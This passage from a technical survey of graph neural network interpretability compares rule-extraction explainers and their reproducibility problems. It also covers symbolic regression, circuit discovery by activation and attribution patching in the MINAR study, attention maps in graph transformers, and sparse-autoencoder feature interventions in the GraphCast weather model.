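A reader can use a rule only if its symbols correspond to subgraphs that occur in the data, a property known as grounding. Armgaan and colleagues criticised GLGExplainer on this point. They replaced each of its clusters with the subgraph nearest the cluster's centre, and counted a concept as present only if a graph contained that subgraph. Agreement fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to zero on BAMultiShapes.

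Even the starting values in that test were far below the published 81% and 96%. For Mutagenicity, Armgaan and colleagues attribute the gap to an information leak: the code that produced the local explanations had excluded training graphs without a nitro or amine group, which steered the explanations towards those groups. They couldn't reproduce the local explanations for the other datasets, and say they emailed the GLGExplainer team but got no reply.

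According to Geng and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues replied that they too had struggled to reproduce their own results consistently, because of the randomness in training. Geng and colleagues call their reproduction largely consistent with the original paper, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement of 57.5% on BAMultiShapes. They add that GLGExplainer's representative subgraphs can be trivial, since a cluster of dissimilar pieces has no good representative.

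Geng and colleagues also criticize GraphTrail's released code. To draw a subgraph, the code merges two copies of a computation tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers. It matches the nodes by their position in a list, but the two lists may be in different orders, so atom types can end up on the wrong nodes. A comment in the code marks the assumption that the orders match as incorrect. According to Geng and colleagues, the GraphTrail team acknowledged the bug and said that impossible structures, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring, can occur and that the team had redrawn the subgraphs in its paper by hand.

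GraphTrail's reported reply is that none of this affects fidelity, which is computed on the trees. That is correct, but users read the drawings. When Geng and colleagues scored the drawn subgraphs instead, GraphTrail's agreement dropped from 74% to 66% on Mutagenicity and from 97% to 50% on BBBP, a dataset about which molecules enter the brain. The score weights the two classes equally, so a rule that always gives the same answer gets 50%. GLGExplainer fell from 58% to 10% on NCI1. The scoring is strict, since it counts a graph as wrong whenever the rules for both classes apply or neither does.

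The bug seems well established, although the critics are the only source for the replies. Geng and colleagues sometimes overstate their case. They write in the introduction that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity is chemically valid, but in their own results 62% are valid, and the figure of zero is for BBBP. The comparison also favours LogicXGNN, because its predicates can count as present when a learned condition holds, while the other methods need an exact match with a drawn subgraph. Much of GraphTrail's loss may also come from a fixable programming error rather than from using trees as concepts.

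### Replacing the message function with an equation

Boolean rules suit concepts that are either present or absent. For quantities, researchers can use symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues applied it to the separate parts of a GNN in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020).

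Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles that attract or repel each other and trained GNNs to predict each particle's acceleration. In Newtonian mechanics, the acceleration is the sum of the forces from the other particles, divided by the mass. Message passing has the same structure, so they expected the messages to behave like forces, and fitted equations to the message and update functions separately.

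Fitting an equation to each learned function separately makes the search much smaller. If each of two functions requires a search through a billion candidate equations, fitting both at once means searching a billion billion pairs, while fitting them one after the other means trying about two billion equations. The equations then replace the learned functions in the network, and a final fit adjusts their constants.

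Whether the messages resembled forces depended on how the network was trained. Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most and tested how well a linear combination of the true force components predicted them, using R² on a scale from 0 to 1. For springs in two dimensions, an ordinary network with 100 message components scored 0.03. A network with a penalty on large messages, which encourages it to use few components, scored 1.00. The penalty failed for charged particles, where the score was 0.004, but a network restricted to two components scored 0.95.

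Even with a perfect score, a network's messages may differ from the true forces. Suppose the true force on a particle has components f and g. A network could send f + g and f − g as its messages, and the update function could recover f as half their sum and g as half their difference. It would make the same predictions as a network that sends f and g directly. This is why Cranmer and colleagues expect messages to match the forces only up to a transformation such as a rotation, and why an equation fitted to one message component may mix several components of the force.

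They also applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and found a new formula for its concentration. The extracted formulas predicted unfamiliar data better than the GNN did. This is useful for physics, but it is a reason for caution when using the formulas to explain the GNN, because they can only be more accurate where their predictions differ from the GNN's.

### Rules that hold on every graph

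A rule is sound for a network if the network gives the predicted class on every possible graph that meets the rule's condition. Agreement on a test set doesn't establish this. Take an invented network that calls a molecule mutagenic when

2 · (number of nitro groups) − 0.1 · (number of carbons outside rings)

is positive. If no test molecule has 20 or more such carbons, the rule "mutagenic if there is a nitro group" never fails on a molecule in the test set. On a molecule with one nitro group and 25 such carbons, the score is −0.5 and the rule fails.

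A rule's soundness is easy to prove for some networks. If a network combines messages by sum or maximum, passes them through ReLUs, and has no negative inputs or weights, adding atoms or bonds never lowers any activation. If such a network scores a nitro group on its own above the threshold for the mutagenic class, that single run proves that it will score every molecule containing a nitro group above the threshold too.

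The guarantee limits what the network can learn. No feature can lower a class's score, so carbons could not count against mutagenicity. The network also could not learn "exactly two of three motifs", because the third motif would have to lower the score. The proof fails with mean pooling, even without negative weights, because additional atoms can dilute the average. Soundness concerns only the output, so a sound rule may not describe how the network computes that output.

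### The same labels from different computations

Two networks can follow the same rule on every test graph and still combine their features differently. Suppose a graph has t triangles and h hexagons, and each network classifies it as positive if its score is above 0. One network computes the score as ReLU(t + h − 1). The other computes it as t − ReLU(t − h), which equals the smaller of t and h.

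| Triangles | Hexagons | ReLU(t + h − 1) | t − ReLU(t − h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If no test graph contains more than one triangle or more than one hexagon, the rule "triangle and hexagon" matches both networks' predictions 100% of the time. However, the first network's prediction violates the rule on a graph with two triangles and no hexagon. If graphs with repeated motifs can't occur, the two networks are equivalent on every input, and we can distinguish them only by changing their internal values. For example, setting t to 2 by hand on a graph with one triangle and one hexagon raises the first network's score to 2 but leaves the second's at 1.

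Real test sets have gaps like this. The BAMultiShapes test set of Azzolin and colleagues contained no graph with all three motifs, so the rules "exactly two" and "at least two" would have scored the same on it. They could tell which rule the network followed only because the training set included a few graphs with all three.

A fitted rule may also describe the dataset better than it describes the network. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree to imitate a GNN, using a logic that can express conditions such as "has at least three carbon neighbours". When this logic can express the true rule behind the labels, the tree is more accurate than the GNN. The tree must then disagree with the GNN on some graphs, and it can't explain the GNN's predictions on those graphs.

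LogicXGNN's result on BAMultiShapes raises the same suspicion. Geng and colleagues say that their method fully recovers the dataset's rule, but the network they were explaining classified only 80.5% of the graphs correctly. A rule that got every label right would therefore agree with the network about 80.5% of the time. Their rules agreed with it only slightly more often, 82.7% of the time, so the recovered rule doesn't describe what the network was doing on the graphs it got wrong.

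Rules tied to hidden activations are arguably more constrained than rules over input subgraphs. A LogicXGNN predicate holds only if particular coordinates pass their thresholds, so a concept that isn't reflected in those coordinates can't have its own predicate. TreeX has to produce a vector that the network's own classifier maps to the right logits, which is harder than matching labels.

But the constraint applies mostly to the rules' vocabulary. LogicXGNN's first decision tree picks coordinates that predict the label, so if three neurons all detect nitro groups, it may choose one and ignore the others. Its second tree then combines the predicates in a new way, whereas the network takes the mean of its activations and applies a linear layer. TreeX keeps the network's classifier but builds the input vector differently, partly by subtracting absent concepts. Activation-based rules are therefore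 better candidates for an explanation, but they still need to be tested by changing the activations.

GraphTrail's Shapley step removes selected trees from the pooled vector and runs the rest of the network. A researcher could use the same step to test a formula by removing the trees for one of its concepts and checking whether the network's label changes as the formula predicts. A formula that passed many such tests would have much better support than one that had only matched labels on unaltered graphs, but the tests would not explain how message passing produced each concept.

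## Circuits that connect input to output

Circuit discovery works on the network itself rather than fitting a formula to its labels. It scores the connections between the network's components by how much some behaviour depends on them, then joins the important ones into a circuit from input to output. Researchers developed the technique for language models, and *MINAR* adapted it to GNNs in February 2026. Its team knew of no earlier attempt to automate circuit discovery in a GNN.

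### Swapping values between two runs

The basic test is activation patching. It needs a clean input and a corrupted one that differ in whatever the behaviour depends on. For a network that computes distances, the corrupted graph might have other edge lengths. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and records the value e that each connection carries, then runs the clean input again with a single connection set to its corrupted value. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define the connection's effect as

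effect = | L(clean input, with e set to e(corrupted)) − L(clean input) |,

where L is a loss or some other score of the output. A harsher variant, which *MINAR* describes, removes the connection altogether. The choice can matter: in language models, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing neurons and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different verdicts on the same neurons.

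Activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, which is slow when there are tens of thousands. Edge attribution patching, the method Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ | (e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · ∂L/∂e |.

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes with the value on the connection. One backward pass computes it for every connection, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace thousands of runs. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from the clean value to the corrupted one, but it often changes. In a small language model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network and correct for it with a second-order term.

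The "or" network from the triangle-and-hexagon example shows how the estimate can fail. Its score is 1 − ReLU(1 − t − h). Suppose the clean graph has both motifs and the corrupted graph has neither. On the clean graph the ReLU is off, so both gradients are 0 and the estimate assigns no effect to either feature, although replacing both together would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) handles flat spots like this by averaging the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted input and the clean one. Along that line, the score rises over the first half and is flat over the second, so the average gradient for each feature is ½.

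| Score | True effect of patching one motif | Gradient estimate | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle and hexagon | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| triangle or hexagon | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The averaged version finds both features in both networks, which is what someone assembling a circuit needs. But its scores, like the Shapley values, are ½ throughout, so they don't distinguish "and" from "or". The scores in the other two columns distinguish the rules but leave both features out of the "or" circuit. A researcher with a ranked list of connections therefore still has to read the weights to learn how the features combine.

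### One score for many nodes

A GNN applies the same neurons at every node, so each connection carries as many values as the graph has nodes. *MINAR* looks for a circuit that holds for all graphs and therefore counts each neuron only once. It averages the scores over the nodes:

score(i, j) = (1 / number of nodes) · Σ (z′(i, v) − z(i, v)) · ∂L/∂z(j), summed over all nodes v.

Here z(i, v) is the activation of neuron i at node v on the clean graph, z′(i, v) is its activation on the corrupted graph, and L compares the network's outputs on the two graphs. The method averages over many pairs of graphs, then takes the absolute value.

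Because the absolute value is taken after the mean, positive and negative scores can cancel. A connection that scores +1 at half of the nodes and −1 at the other half gets a final score of 0, even if the network depends on it at every node. *MINAR* notes that another kind of pooling could replace the mean. Averaging the absolute values would avoid the cancellation.

The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the clean one, and only the numbers attached to them differ. Every activation therefore has an exact counterpart in the other run, which would not be true if nodes were removed. Because the graph's structure stays the same, the scores cannot directly measure how the network responds to structural changes.

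Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can produce a circuit with dead ends. For example, a connection might score 10 but lead to a neuron whose outgoing connections all score 0.1. A simple ranking would keep the first connection and drop the others, so the neuron's value would not reach the output. To avoid this, *MINAR* takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the path from input to output through it with the largest total score, and adds the whole path. It does this K times, so K is the number of paths added. Because values only move forward through the layers, finding each path takes no longer than building the list of connections did. The finished circuit always connects input to output and can replace the full network in a test.

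### Ten connections for shortest paths

The first test was a network for which theory predicts the circuit. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, designed a GNN to learn the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard way to find each node's shortest distance from a source. The algorithm starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else (1,000 in the *MINAR* experiments). In each round, every node v computes

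new d(v) = min( d(u) + w(u, v) ), taken over v itself and all its neighbours u,

where w(u, v) is the length of the edge, and 0 from a node to itself. For example, suppose node A is 5 away from the source along a direct edge, node B is 2 away, and an edge of length 1 joins A and B. After one round A holds 5 and B holds 2. In the next round A compares its own 5 with 0 + 5 from the source and 2 + 1 from B, and changes to 3.

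Message passing suits this algorithm. Nerem and colleagues' network takes the minimum of the messages by design, so it only has to learn to add a distance to an edge length. It has to do this inside the message function, before the messages merge, for the same reason that Gilmer and colleagues' networks have to pair atoms with bonds there.

Each round needs five weights. In the message function, two weights add d(u) and w(u, v) in one hidden neuron, and a third carries the sum to the output. In the update function, two more carry the minimum through its two layers. Two rounds therefore need ten weights. Nerem and colleagues proved that good accuracy on their training graphs requires at least mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, where m is the number of layers in each learned function, L is the number of message-passing rounds and K is the number of steps of the algorithm. When all three equal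 2, this minimum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, the same as the number of weights counted above.

The ten weights don't all have to be 1. If the first round stores twice the true distance, the second can double each edge length before adding it and then halve the result, since 2d + 2w = 2(d + w). The values of single neurons might not match any distance in the graph, but the scales cancel along the path.

*MINAR* trained a two-round network of this kind, with 18,240 connections, on graphs of at most six nodes. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all weights to the loss, pushed unneeded weights towards 0. The corrupted graphs had every edge length set to 0 and the starting values swapped, so that the source had 1,000 and all other nodes had 0. The method returned a circuit with the predicted ten connections.

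On 300 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the loss rose to about 21,871. The circuit is thus both sufficient and necessary, but the size of the last number means little because the loss adds up |1 − true distance / predicted distance| over the nodes within two steps of the source. A prediction of 0.001 for a true distance of 3, for example, adds 2,999. A loss in the tens of thousands shows that many predictions had shrunk to a small fraction of the true distances.

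Four more training runs from other starting points gave circuits that worked the same way with different neurons. This is reassuring, but the test was easy. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights, without any patching, found the same ten because the L1 penalty had already done most of the selection. The experiment shows that the method can find a correct answer, but gives no reason to prefer it to the much simpler ranking by weight.

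### A minimum built from ReLUs

In the main experiment of *MINAR*, the architecture computed the minimum. A variant in the appendix shows more about how a network combines two quantities. Its nodes did not receive their own messages, so the network had to learn to compare a node's current distance s with the shortest distance n available through its neighbours. The network still succeeded, with a test loss of 0.0642, and the method extracted a circuit of 17 connections with a loss of 0.0599.

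By reading the weights, the team found a neuron in this circuit that computes

0.9620 · ReLU(0.5905 · n − 0.6102 · s).

It is roughly proportional to n − s when the neighbours' offer is worse than the current distance, and 0 otherwise. Another neuron carries n forward, and the next round can subtract a rescaled copy of the difference from it. The result is

min(n, s) = n − ReLU(n − s),

the same formula that gave the smaller of two motif counts, and with it an "and", in the earlier examples. There it was one possibility among several. Here it describes weights that a trained GNN really has.

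The learned version is slightly off. Because 0.6102 is larger than 0.5905, the neuron switches on only when n exceeds s by more than about 3.3%. If n is 2% too large, the network keeps n and makes a 2% error. Someone fitting a formula to the network's outputs would probably have treated an error this small as noise.

### The circuit shrinks after the network works

The full shortest-path network did well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs. The ten connections of the final circuit, run alone, did not work until about epoch 3,000. In between, *MINAR* found larger circuits that did:

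| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| end of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

The network without self-messages took much longer. Its circuit still had 20 connections at epoch 10,000 and reached 17 only at around 18,000.

*MINAR* argues that the extra connections were a necessary part of the early circuit, unlike the rough heuristics that researchers have seen other networks learn first and discard once a better circuit has formed. Consistent with this, the final ten connections could not yet do the job without the extra ones. But the search does not guarantee the smallest possible circuit, so the 73 connections at epoch 1,000 may include some that the network didn't need.

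The L1 penalty explains why the circuit would shrink. Suppose the network has to pass a value unchanged through two weights in a row. One path with two weights of 1 does this with a penalty of 2. Four parallel paths with all weights equal to ½ each deliver a quarter of the value, so together they give the same result, but with a penalty of 4. Merging the paths lowers the penalty without changing any prediction, so it can continue long after the predictions have stopped improving. Without such a penalty, training is less likely to merge the paths, and the circuit for the same algorithm could stay large and hard to read.

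### A distance that doubles as a yes-or-no answer

In a second experiment, the network had to predict each node's distance and whether the source could reach the node within two steps. The standard method for determining reachability is breadth-first search, which marks the source and then repeatedly marks the neighbours of marked nodes. The input included a separate mark for this task, 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. On the test graphs, the network had a loss of 0.0519 for the distances and an accuracy of 1.00 for reachability.

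The circuit had 11 of the network's 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the one for shortest paths alone. Nothing in it performed a breadth-first search. The logit for "reachable" was

−0.2927 × (a neuron that represents the distance) + 2.6463,

which is positive when the neuron is below about 9.04. At a neuron value of 4, the logit is about 1.48 and the network gives an 81% probability that the node is reachable. A node that the source can't reach keeps its starting value of 1,000, so its logit is far below 0.

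Reachability can be derived correctly from distance with a cutoff just below the starting value, which is larger than the length of any path in these graphs. But the learned cutoff of 9.04 is too low. If long edges bring the neuron's value to 20 at a node the source can reach, the formula gives that node only a 4% probability of being reachable. The neuron may hold a multiple of the distance, so 9.04 is not necessarily a length in the graph. Whatever the multiple, making every edge a hundred times longer could reverse many of the answers without changing which nodes are reachable.

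The network was perfectly accurate on a test set containing graphs more than thirty times as large as those in training, so testing on larger graphs didn't reveal the shortcut. The formula implies that a small graph with long edges would expose it. *MINAR* doesn't report that experiment, which would have confirmed the explanation by testing its prediction on new inputs.

The circuit may also be incomplete. On its own, it classified 98.3% of the nodes correctly, while the full network classified essentially all of them correctly, so some of the other 18,421 connections must help predict reachability, at least on the remaining nodes. The claim that the network relies entirely on distance is therefore a little too strong, even though removing the circuit lowered the accuracy to 82.0%, which is what a network would get by calling every node reachable.

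### Seven algorithms in one network

The third network in *MINAR*, a harder case, performs seven textbook algorithms. Each algorithm has its own input and output layer, and all seven share a two-layer GNN with 99,712 connections, which the network applies repeatedly. The network was trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes, and its accuracy on larger graphs was uneven.

| Algorithm | What the network predicts | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
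|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | each node's predecessor when the search spreads evenly from the source | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | each node's predecessor when the search follows every branch to its end | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra | each node's predecessor on the shortest path | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | the same | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim | each node's predecessor in the cheapest tree that connects all nodes | 81.2% | 48.2% |
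| Articulation points | nodes whose removal would split the graph | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | edges whose removal would split the graph | 78.7% | 88.2% |

For each task, the team set all the inputs of the corrupted graphs to 0 and built circuits with K up to 3,000. They rated each circuit by how well the network performed with only that circuit and how badly it performed without it. Patching now clearly outperformed ranking connections by weight on most tasks. This makes sense because the network uses the same weights for all seven algorithms, so ranking by weight can't identify which connections each algorithm uses.

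Surprisingly, a third score, the gradient of the loss with respect to the connection's weight, often did better than both versions of attribution patching. In the shortest-path network, it had been the only score to miss the ten-connection circuit, needing 12 connections instead.

The two kinds of score are closely related. By the chain rule, if the corrupted output stays fixed, the weight gradient is the activation of neuron i times the gradient at the input of neuron j, summed over the nodes. Attribution patching replaces the activation in this product with the change in neuron i's activation. When all the inputs of the corrupted graph are 0, many activations probably fall to near 0 as well, and for those neurons the change is roughly the negative of the activation.

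Neither score, as printed, includes the weight of the connection, although neuron j receives neuron i's activation multiplied by that weight. A connection with a weight of 0.001 could therefore score as high as one with a weight of 1. The patching formula doesn't need this factor in language models, because the output of one component enters the next one's input unchanged. Unless the released code adds the weight, attribution patching estimates activation patching less accurately here than in language models, which may be another reason why the simple gradient performs about as well as attribution patching.

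At K = 500, every circuit contained less than 1% of the connections. The team measured the overlap between two tasks' circuits by dividing the total absolute weight of the connections they share by the total for all connections in either circuit. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge lengths, shared much of their circuits. So did depth-first search, articulation points and bridges, and the textbook methods for the last two start with a depth-first search. Such shared parts could explain why training a GNN on related algorithms together sometimes improves its performance on each.

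Some of the overlap may come from the design of the corrupted graphs. The corrupted graphs for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford lack the same three inputs: the mark on the source, the positions that number the nodes, and the edge lengths. Connections that bring in edge lengths would score highly for all three tasks, however the network used the lengths afterwards. The overlap between depth-first search and the other two tasks is harder to explain this way, because their corruptions differ. But the network gets only 36% of the depth-first answers right on large graphs, so the circuit can't fully implement depth-first search.

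Leaving the edges unchanged is also a problem for articulation points and bridges. Whether removing a node would split the graph depends only on the structure, which is the same in the clean and corrupted graphs. The scores can therefore only reflect how the network uses the positions, most likely as labels to tell the nodes apart. *MINAR* suggests changing the edges as well for such tasks, but does not test this.

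### Maps of attention

Graph transformers let information pass between any two nodes in a single layer, whether or not an edge joins them. Each attention head gives every node a set of weights that add up to 1, and the node receives the average of all the nodes' vectors (after a learned transformation) with those weights. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, summarise all the weights of a network in a single map. They average the weight matrices of the heads in each layer and multiply the results across layers:

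A = A(2) · A(1).

If a node gives weight 0.5 to B in the second layer, and B gives weight 0.4 to C in the first, the route through B adds 0.2 to the node's entry for C. These products resemble the walks of GNN-LRP, with one factor per layer. But the map is much coarser than a circuit of neurons, because it shows which nodes information may have come from but not which features it carried or how the network combined them.

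El and colleagues built such maps for seven datasets in which a network classifies the nodes of a single large graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They kept only the stronger entries and compared them with the actual edges. The agreement (F1, where 100% is perfect) was between 28% and 86% in networks biased towards nearby nodes, and always below 4% in networks without that bias. The low agreement is less surprising given that the unbiased networks' update formula doesn't include the edges, so they could only be inferred from the nodes' contents.

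On datasets where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, the two kinds of network had similar accuracy but very different maps. In the biased networks, nodes gave most weight to themselves. In the unbiased networks, all the other nodes gave a lot of weight to a few "reference nodes", and El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies nodes by comparing them with these reference nodes.

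More recent evidence makes that reading doubtful. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) trained graph transformers on molecules of about 23 atoms and removed all attention to the atom that received the most. In networks with standard dot-product attention, this produced only 1.00 to 1.22 times as much error as removing attention to a random atom. In GRIT, which computes attention differently, it produced about twice as much error as removing attention to a random atom.

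Attention weights don't show the size of the vectors they multiply. In one of the dot-product networks, the most-attended atom sent out a vector only about a tenth of the average length. With a weight of 0.9, that vector contributes about 0.09 times the average length, less than an average vector with a weight of 0.1. El and colleagues' networks also use dot products, so some of their reference nodes could be equally unimportant, although molecules and web pages may differ. El and colleagues acknowledge that their maps leave out nonlinear steps and that they tried only networks with one or two layers and heads. The formula also omits the copy of its own vector that each node carries from layer to layer.

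Removing a head and measuring the change in the output is a better guide to its importance than the look of its attention map. *DARTS-GT* (2025) did this for a graph transformer on a peptide with 209 nodes. The largest change, 0.317, came from removing a head with a sparse and inconspicuous map, while removing a head with a much more colourful map changed the output by 0.113. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used similar ablations to find a circuit in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Zeroing the heads one at a time showed that two of the 16 mattered most, consistently across five training runs, and patching along particular routes showed how the important heads feed into one another. That network treats its particles much like the nodes of a fully connected graph, but it doesn't pass messages along given edges. As of early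 October 2026, there appears to have been no circuit search on a message-passing GNN since *MINAR*.

### From algorithms to molecules

All the networks in *MINAR* imitate known algorithms, so the researchers knew which inputs to corrupt and could recognise a correct circuit. For a network that labels molecules as mutagenic, someone would first have to choose a behaviour to explain. The network's response to nitro groups would be a feasible choice. If the graph leaves out hydrogen atoms, changing the nitrogen and both oxygens to carbons gives an ordinary hydrocarbon group with the same bonds, and the high-scoring connections would be those that respond to the difference. Rings would be much harder. Corrupting a graph without changing its edges leaves its rings intact, so the method in its present form could not isolate the circuit for "triangle and hexagon".

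The clearest circuits also came from networks that had hardly any other weights left after training. In the shortest-path circuit, one neuron holds one quantity, which is easy to interpret. Ordinary GNNs separate features less cleanly. In Pertl and colleagues' networks, triangles and squares often shared a direction. When they do, a circuit for a label that depends on triangles would probably include neurons that also respond to squares, without showing which feature mattered.

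A small circuit that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes earlier experiments on small networks in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. Nerem and colleagues' proof limits this problem for the shortest-path network by showing that any accurate solution with ten weights must work in essentially the same way. No comparable proof covers the seven-algorithm network or a network trained on molecules.

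## Feature interventions in the weather model GraphCast

The circuits in *MINAR* came from networks that imitate textbook algorithms. In large GNNs built for practical tasks, researchers have so far changed one or a few features at a time and measured how the output changes. Most of this work concerns GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model (*GraphCast*, 2022). It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction can serve as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

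GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters. Its encoder transfers the weather data from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes around the globe. Sixteen processor layers then each perform one round of message passing, and a decoder turns the result back into fields such as wind, temperature and pressure. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, gives the full mesh. The full mesh keeps the edges of the coarser versions, so some nodes have both short edges and edges thousands of kilometres long.

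At each layer, node i computes

new v(i) = v(i) + N( v(i), Σ E( e(s, i), v(s), v(i) ) ), summed over all nodes s with an edge to i,

where v(i) is the node's vector of 512 neurons, e(s, i) is a vector belonging to the edge, and N and E are small neural networks. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The edge vectors also change from layer to layer, which gives information a second way to travel forwards.

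### A dictionary for 512 neurons

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for features in GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the dictionary method for separating features that share neurons. Their main one has 4,096 directions for the 512 neurons and rebuilds each node vector from at most 32 of them:

a = TopK( W_enc · (v − b) )

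v̂ = W_dec · a + b

The encoder subtracts a constant offset b from the node's vector v, then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc to give every feature a score. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to 0, giving the activations a. Each column of W_dec is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and v̂ is the reconstructed vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to bring v̂ close to v. A second term in the loss trains features that have not reached the top 32 for a long time, since otherwise much of the dictionary would stay unused.

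Nothing in this training refers to storms or seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step on every six-hourly atmospheric state in 40 years of records. The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations, which GraphCast was also trained on. The runs produced 2.39 billion node vectors per layer, and MacMillan and Ouellette concentrated on layer 8, in the middle of the network.

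A feature in an SAE's dictionary may combine things that the network computes separately and that later layers also read separately. For example, an SAE for two neurons might have a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an encoder that scores each direction by its dot product with the vector and keeps only the top score. The vector (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 4 and 5, so the SAE keeps the third feature and reconstructs the vector exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). But the network could also have produced (3, 4) by writing the first feature with strength 3 and the second with strength 4. The SAE uses one feature because that description is sparser.

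### One feature for cyclones

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used an existing dataset of weather maps on which people had marked cyclones. For each feature, they trained a probe to predict from that feature's activation alone whether a node lies inside a cyclone. The probe for feature 3243 did best, with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone and the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags. On maps, the feature's activation follows individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

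The F1 gap is real but probably overstates the SAE's advantage. Nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so even a low false-positive rate greatly reduces F1. A neuron that fired at 90% of cyclone nodes and 1% of the others would score about 0.02. MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron result essentially random, but at that ratio a coin toss would score about 0.0002. F1 also suits TopK features, which are exactly 0 at most nodes, whereas an ordinary neuron is usually nonzero everywhere.

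For atmospheric rivers, however, the long bands of moist air that carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles, a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, which was competitive with the SAE features. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that these rivers are easy to detect because they correlate strongly with the amount of vapour in the air. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure system holds up the usual movement of weather, no feature in any of their SAEs scored above 0.1. According to Liu and colleagues, whose cyclone study is discussed below, Mathai and colleagues reported in 2026 that GraphCast's features for atmospheric rivers track a river's intensity and persist through the layers.

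A network can forecast something well without having an internal feature for it. *GraphCast* reports forecasts of vapour transport in atmospheric rivers that are 10 to 25% better than those of HRES, a leading conventional system. But vapour transport is calculated from the predicted wind and humidity after the network has run. A network could therefore do well on it by forecasting those two fields accurately, without a feature that represents atmospheric rivers.

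Two features seemed to track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the network infers the extent of the ice, but they note that they show only a correlation. Ice also varies with the seasons and with surface temperature, which the network receives. When they repeated the training on a GraphCast with random weights, those features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone is not evidence that the network learned anything. The random network's features were mostly active over fixed regions, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather.

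### Scaling the feature in Hurricane Ida

A feature that appears wherever there is a cyclone might still be a bystander. It could also be something cruder than a cyclone detector, such as a threshold on how fast the air rotates. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by 1 + γ at layer 8, decoded the result, and added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

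v(modified) = v + γ · a(f) · d(f),

where a(f) is the feature's activation at the node and d(f) its direction. With γ = 0.1 the feature becomes 10% stronger wherever it is active, and nodes where it is inactive do not change.

The forecast started on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly, and the feature was changed at each of the 40 steps. Across seven values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5, a higher value gave a stronger storm, with faster winds and lower central pressure. At every value below 0.5, the storm kept roughly to its path and died away over land, but at 0.5 it grew without limit. Each forecast becomes the next input, so a stronger storm probably activates the feature more strongly at the next step, where the intervention multiplies it again. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

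They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pull towards low pressure has to balance the forces that push the circling air outwards:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f · v,

where v is the wind speed around the eye, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye and Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the pressure surface to slope by about 3.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 50 metres per second requires about 5.4. An intervention that simply turned up the wind by a quarter would break this balance unless the slope also rose by more than half. For moderate values of γ the wind and the slope changed together as the equation demands. Two general laws, the conservation of mass and the balance between pressure and gravity in the vertical,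 also held approximately.

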